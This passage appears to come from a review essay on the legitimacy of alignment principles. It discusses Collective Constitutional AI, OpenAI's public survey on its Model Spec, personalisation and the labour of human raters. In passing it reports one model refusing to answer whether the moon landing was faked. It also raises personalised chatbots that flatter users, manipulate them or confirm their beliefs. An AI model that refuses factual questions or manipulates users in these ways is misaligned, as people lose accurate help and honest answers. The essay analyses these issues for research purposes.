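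But neither expert can say how hard the chatbot should press her not to fast if she understands the risk and still wants to. That depends on how much weight to give her health, her faith and her right to decide. Experts can inform the choice, for example by estimating how often people in her position end up in hospital, but a medical degree gives a doctor no special standing to make it for her.

Some expertise comes from experience rather than training. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can often see harms that outsiders miss. For example, a blind user will notice that a reply relies on a diagram before a sighted engineer does. On this view, a developer who wants evidence about harm needs a wide range of raters, including people from groups too small to appear often in a representative sample.

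Bai and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might one day oversee alignment data. It could resist commercial pressure better than a company's own staff. People would still dispute which experts to appoint, and ethicists disagree about many of the questions the organisation would have to answer, so expertise would help least with the questions people most want settled.

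### Asking the public to write the principles

People who have to live with a technology have a claim to help decide how it behaves, whether or not they have special knowledge. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to put this into practice by training a model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit.

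They recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilot studies with them had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. Before adding a statement, each participant had to vote on at least 30, or on all of them if there were fewer. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

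The researchers removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant and unintelligible statements, leaving 275. They also removed proposals that a constitution couldn't carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity. Polis then divided participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g, s)$$

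This measure multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees. If 86% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.73. If one group is twice the size of the other, a statement that 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with has the support of about 73% of all participants but scores only 0.29. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the first statement would get in. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.

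The rule protects the smaller group from principles it rejects, but it also leaves out most of what the two groups disagree about. A constitution made this way may not cover the questions that most need a collective decision, which leaves the model or its developers to answer them. Huang and colleagues also left the trade-offs between accepted principles to the model.

The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity, clear language and the needs of people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers turned each statement into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so both models still learned helpfulness from the same human ratings.

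The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Human raters saw no significant difference in helpfulness. The difference in harm was barely significant, and so small that raters would favour one model only about 53% of the time. The paper labels the harm score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information, the model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories.

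This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model less capable. It doesn't show that public authorship reduced the bias, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles and got the same result. The experiment tested the constitution's content, while any advantage in legitimacy has to come from how people chose it.

Aligning a model with the public may not mean making it share the public's opinions. Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers to political survey questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The answers of the model with the public's constitution were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles on impartiality. People who have strong views may still want a chatbot that keeps out of politics.

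The same model was more likely to answer questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

### Asking the public about the company's principles

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from the Model Spec, a document the company's staff had already written. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part without reading it. About a third lived in the US, and all could read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts about sensitive subjects, ranked four replies to each, and explained the ranking. Three of the replies were written to reflect different opinions about the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

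The researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure reflects the ranker's earlier training as well as support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Its rankings might have matched participants' fairly often even without the Spec. Having the same model rank the replies without the Spec would show how much of the agreement depends on the Spec.

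OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. A researcher read participants' explanations, and an automated process searched for edits that would bring the ranker closer to participants. The researcher noticed things the automated process missed, such as that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. Company staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists a change to the guidance on political content for broad audiences among the adopted changes. OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular audiences.

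OpenAI had sensible reasons to hesitate. A participant who sees one tailored political message has no reason to think about how millions of them could affect an election. Participants also judged erotica without considering children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. More deliberation could address this, for example if participants saw evidence about such risks before ranking anything, but OpenAI weighed the risks itself.

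In Coyne's terms, participants therefore gave evidence of the public's views but had no authority over the outcome. OpenAI acknowledges that it was less likely to adopt a change the more fundamental the rule was, and that it never showed participants the final proposals to check whether it had understood their views. It also lists the heavy use of automation as a possible threat to legitimacy.

Chalkidis slightly overstates the case when he writes that mainstream developers had not yet put participatory ideas into practice. OpenAI promised to change the Spec after its survey, and Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3. Chalkidis himself thinks the principle probably came from the work of Huang and colleagues. These changes are small, and the companies could have declined to make them.

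### Letting users choose

If people want different things, developers could also give each of them a different model. Gârbacea argues that a reward averaged over everyone fits a user who doesn't exist, while a personalised model could give direct answers to people who like them and carefully qualified answers to people who don't. Developers can personalise a model by describing the user's preferences in the prompt or by training a small set of extra parameters for each user.

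Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a set of personalisation tasks. Such results show that a model can learn a person's habits from examples, but not that doing so makes the person better off.

Personalisation is easiest to defend when a preference affects only the user. Nobody else is harmed if an engineer gets equations instead of analogies. Gârbacea would let users decide style, format and technical level, but would require safeguards for value-laden subjects and vulnerable people. Standards for accuracy, safety and protection of third parties would be the same for everyone, so a user who consistently asked for misinformation about vaccines still wouldn't get it.

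Flattery is harder to classify. A user who likes hearing that his business plan is brilliant may be expressing a preference about tone, which Gârbacea would let him choose. But a model can satisfy him without stating anything false, by praising the plan's strengths and mentioning its fatal weakness only in the last line. Gârbacea recognises that personalised systems could manipulate people, confirm their existing beliefs and gradually change what they want. The proposed remedies include letting users inspect and delete what the model has learned about them, and making sure they still see opposing views.

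Using a single model for everyone also has a drawback. Gârbacea cites research in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after extensive use of language models. Refusing to personalise a model therefore doesn't stop a developer from influencing people's opinions.

Personalisation means fewer questions need a single answer, which makes the remaining disputes easier to manage. It can't resolve them, because someone still has to decide what users may not change. Gârbacea proposes setting those limits by open deliberation, which again raises the questions of who takes part and whether the company has to listen.

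### The people who do the rating

Raters influence a model more directly than almost anyone else, but they usually have little say in what it should do. Companies write the instructions, choose the prompts and decide which raters to keep. A contractor who depends on the next batch of work has a reason to guess what the client wants, even if the instructions ask for her own opinion. Paid rating therefore tends towards extension, whatever role the developer intended.

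Coyne considers the objection that raters can't have independent authority while they answer to the designers, and replies that powerful bodies can create roles that are independent of them, as governments do with some agencies. The head of an independent agency usually has a legal mandate and is hard to dismiss for an unwelcome decision. The comparison works only if raters have similar protection, and InstructGPT's raters did not.

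Information about pay is scarce. Huang and colleagues report that they paid the US raters who compared their finished models at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. The best-known figures about low pay concern a different kind of work. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling text for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama. They labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that a classifier could learn to detect such material. They weren't ranking a chatbot's replies for RLHF, so we can't infer from their wages what InstructGPT's raters earned.

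The distinction matters for describing how RLHF works, but the Kenyan workers' treatment is no less relevant to how companies build safe chatbots. Someone has to read a great deal of abusive text to build a filter that blocks it. The two jobs can also overlap, since Anthropic's raters deliberately provoked harmful replies to compare them.

Chalkidis argues that companies now hide this labour, because their recent reports rarely explain how they hire and train raters. According to Anthropic's documentation, outside platforms engage and manage its data workers. Under this arrangement, a rater who thinks an instruction is wrong may have no way to tell the people who wrote it.

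Raters have a strong claim to fair pay, support when they handle disturbing material, and a way to challenge instructions. They also see more borderline cases than anyone else, so they are likely to know where a rule fails. But none of this gives 40 contractors the right to decide what a model tells everyone else. Coyne thinks nobody gains this authority just by working as a rater. A company that wants representatives has to select people for that role.

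### Legitimate or merely popular

A procedure is popular if people like its results, and legitimate if those who made the decision had the right to make it for everyone, including people who disagree. OpenAI's 80% agreement is evidence of popularity. People can also accept a decision they dislike because they think the procedure was fair. Gabriel had roughly this in mind when he proposed looking for principles that are widely held to be fair.

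Researchers could test for this by asking people who disagree with a panel's decision. Suppose a panel decides that a chatbot should decline to say which party's tax plan is better. The researchers would find people who wanted the chatbot to answer, then tell a random half that a representative panel made the decision and the other half that company staff did. If the first half were much more willing to accept the rule, the panel's involvement would have made the rule more acceptable to people who disagree with its content.

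The procedure has to be fair as well as accepted, because people can accept an unfair procedure that they don't understand. People who will be affected need a fair chance to take part, and 1,002 American adults can't represent users in Nigeria or Japan. Participants need to see the arguments and trade-offs and check the final wording. The developer then has to show that the trained model follows the result, which Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure.

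The company also has to give up some control. It could commit in advance to carry out the panel's decision, or to publish its reasons for refusing and let someone independent review them. Coyne accepts that even representatives with real authority can have limited discretion, and a company could reasonably rule out illegal or dangerous behaviour before the panel meets. But if it sets the limits after seeing the panel's decision, participants are only advising it.

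Binding panel decisions could make it less clear who is responsible for harm. If a panel allows a kind of reply that later hurts someone, the company may say that the public chose it. But the company would still have built the model, selected the panel and profited from the product, so the procedure should state beforehand that the company remains responsible.
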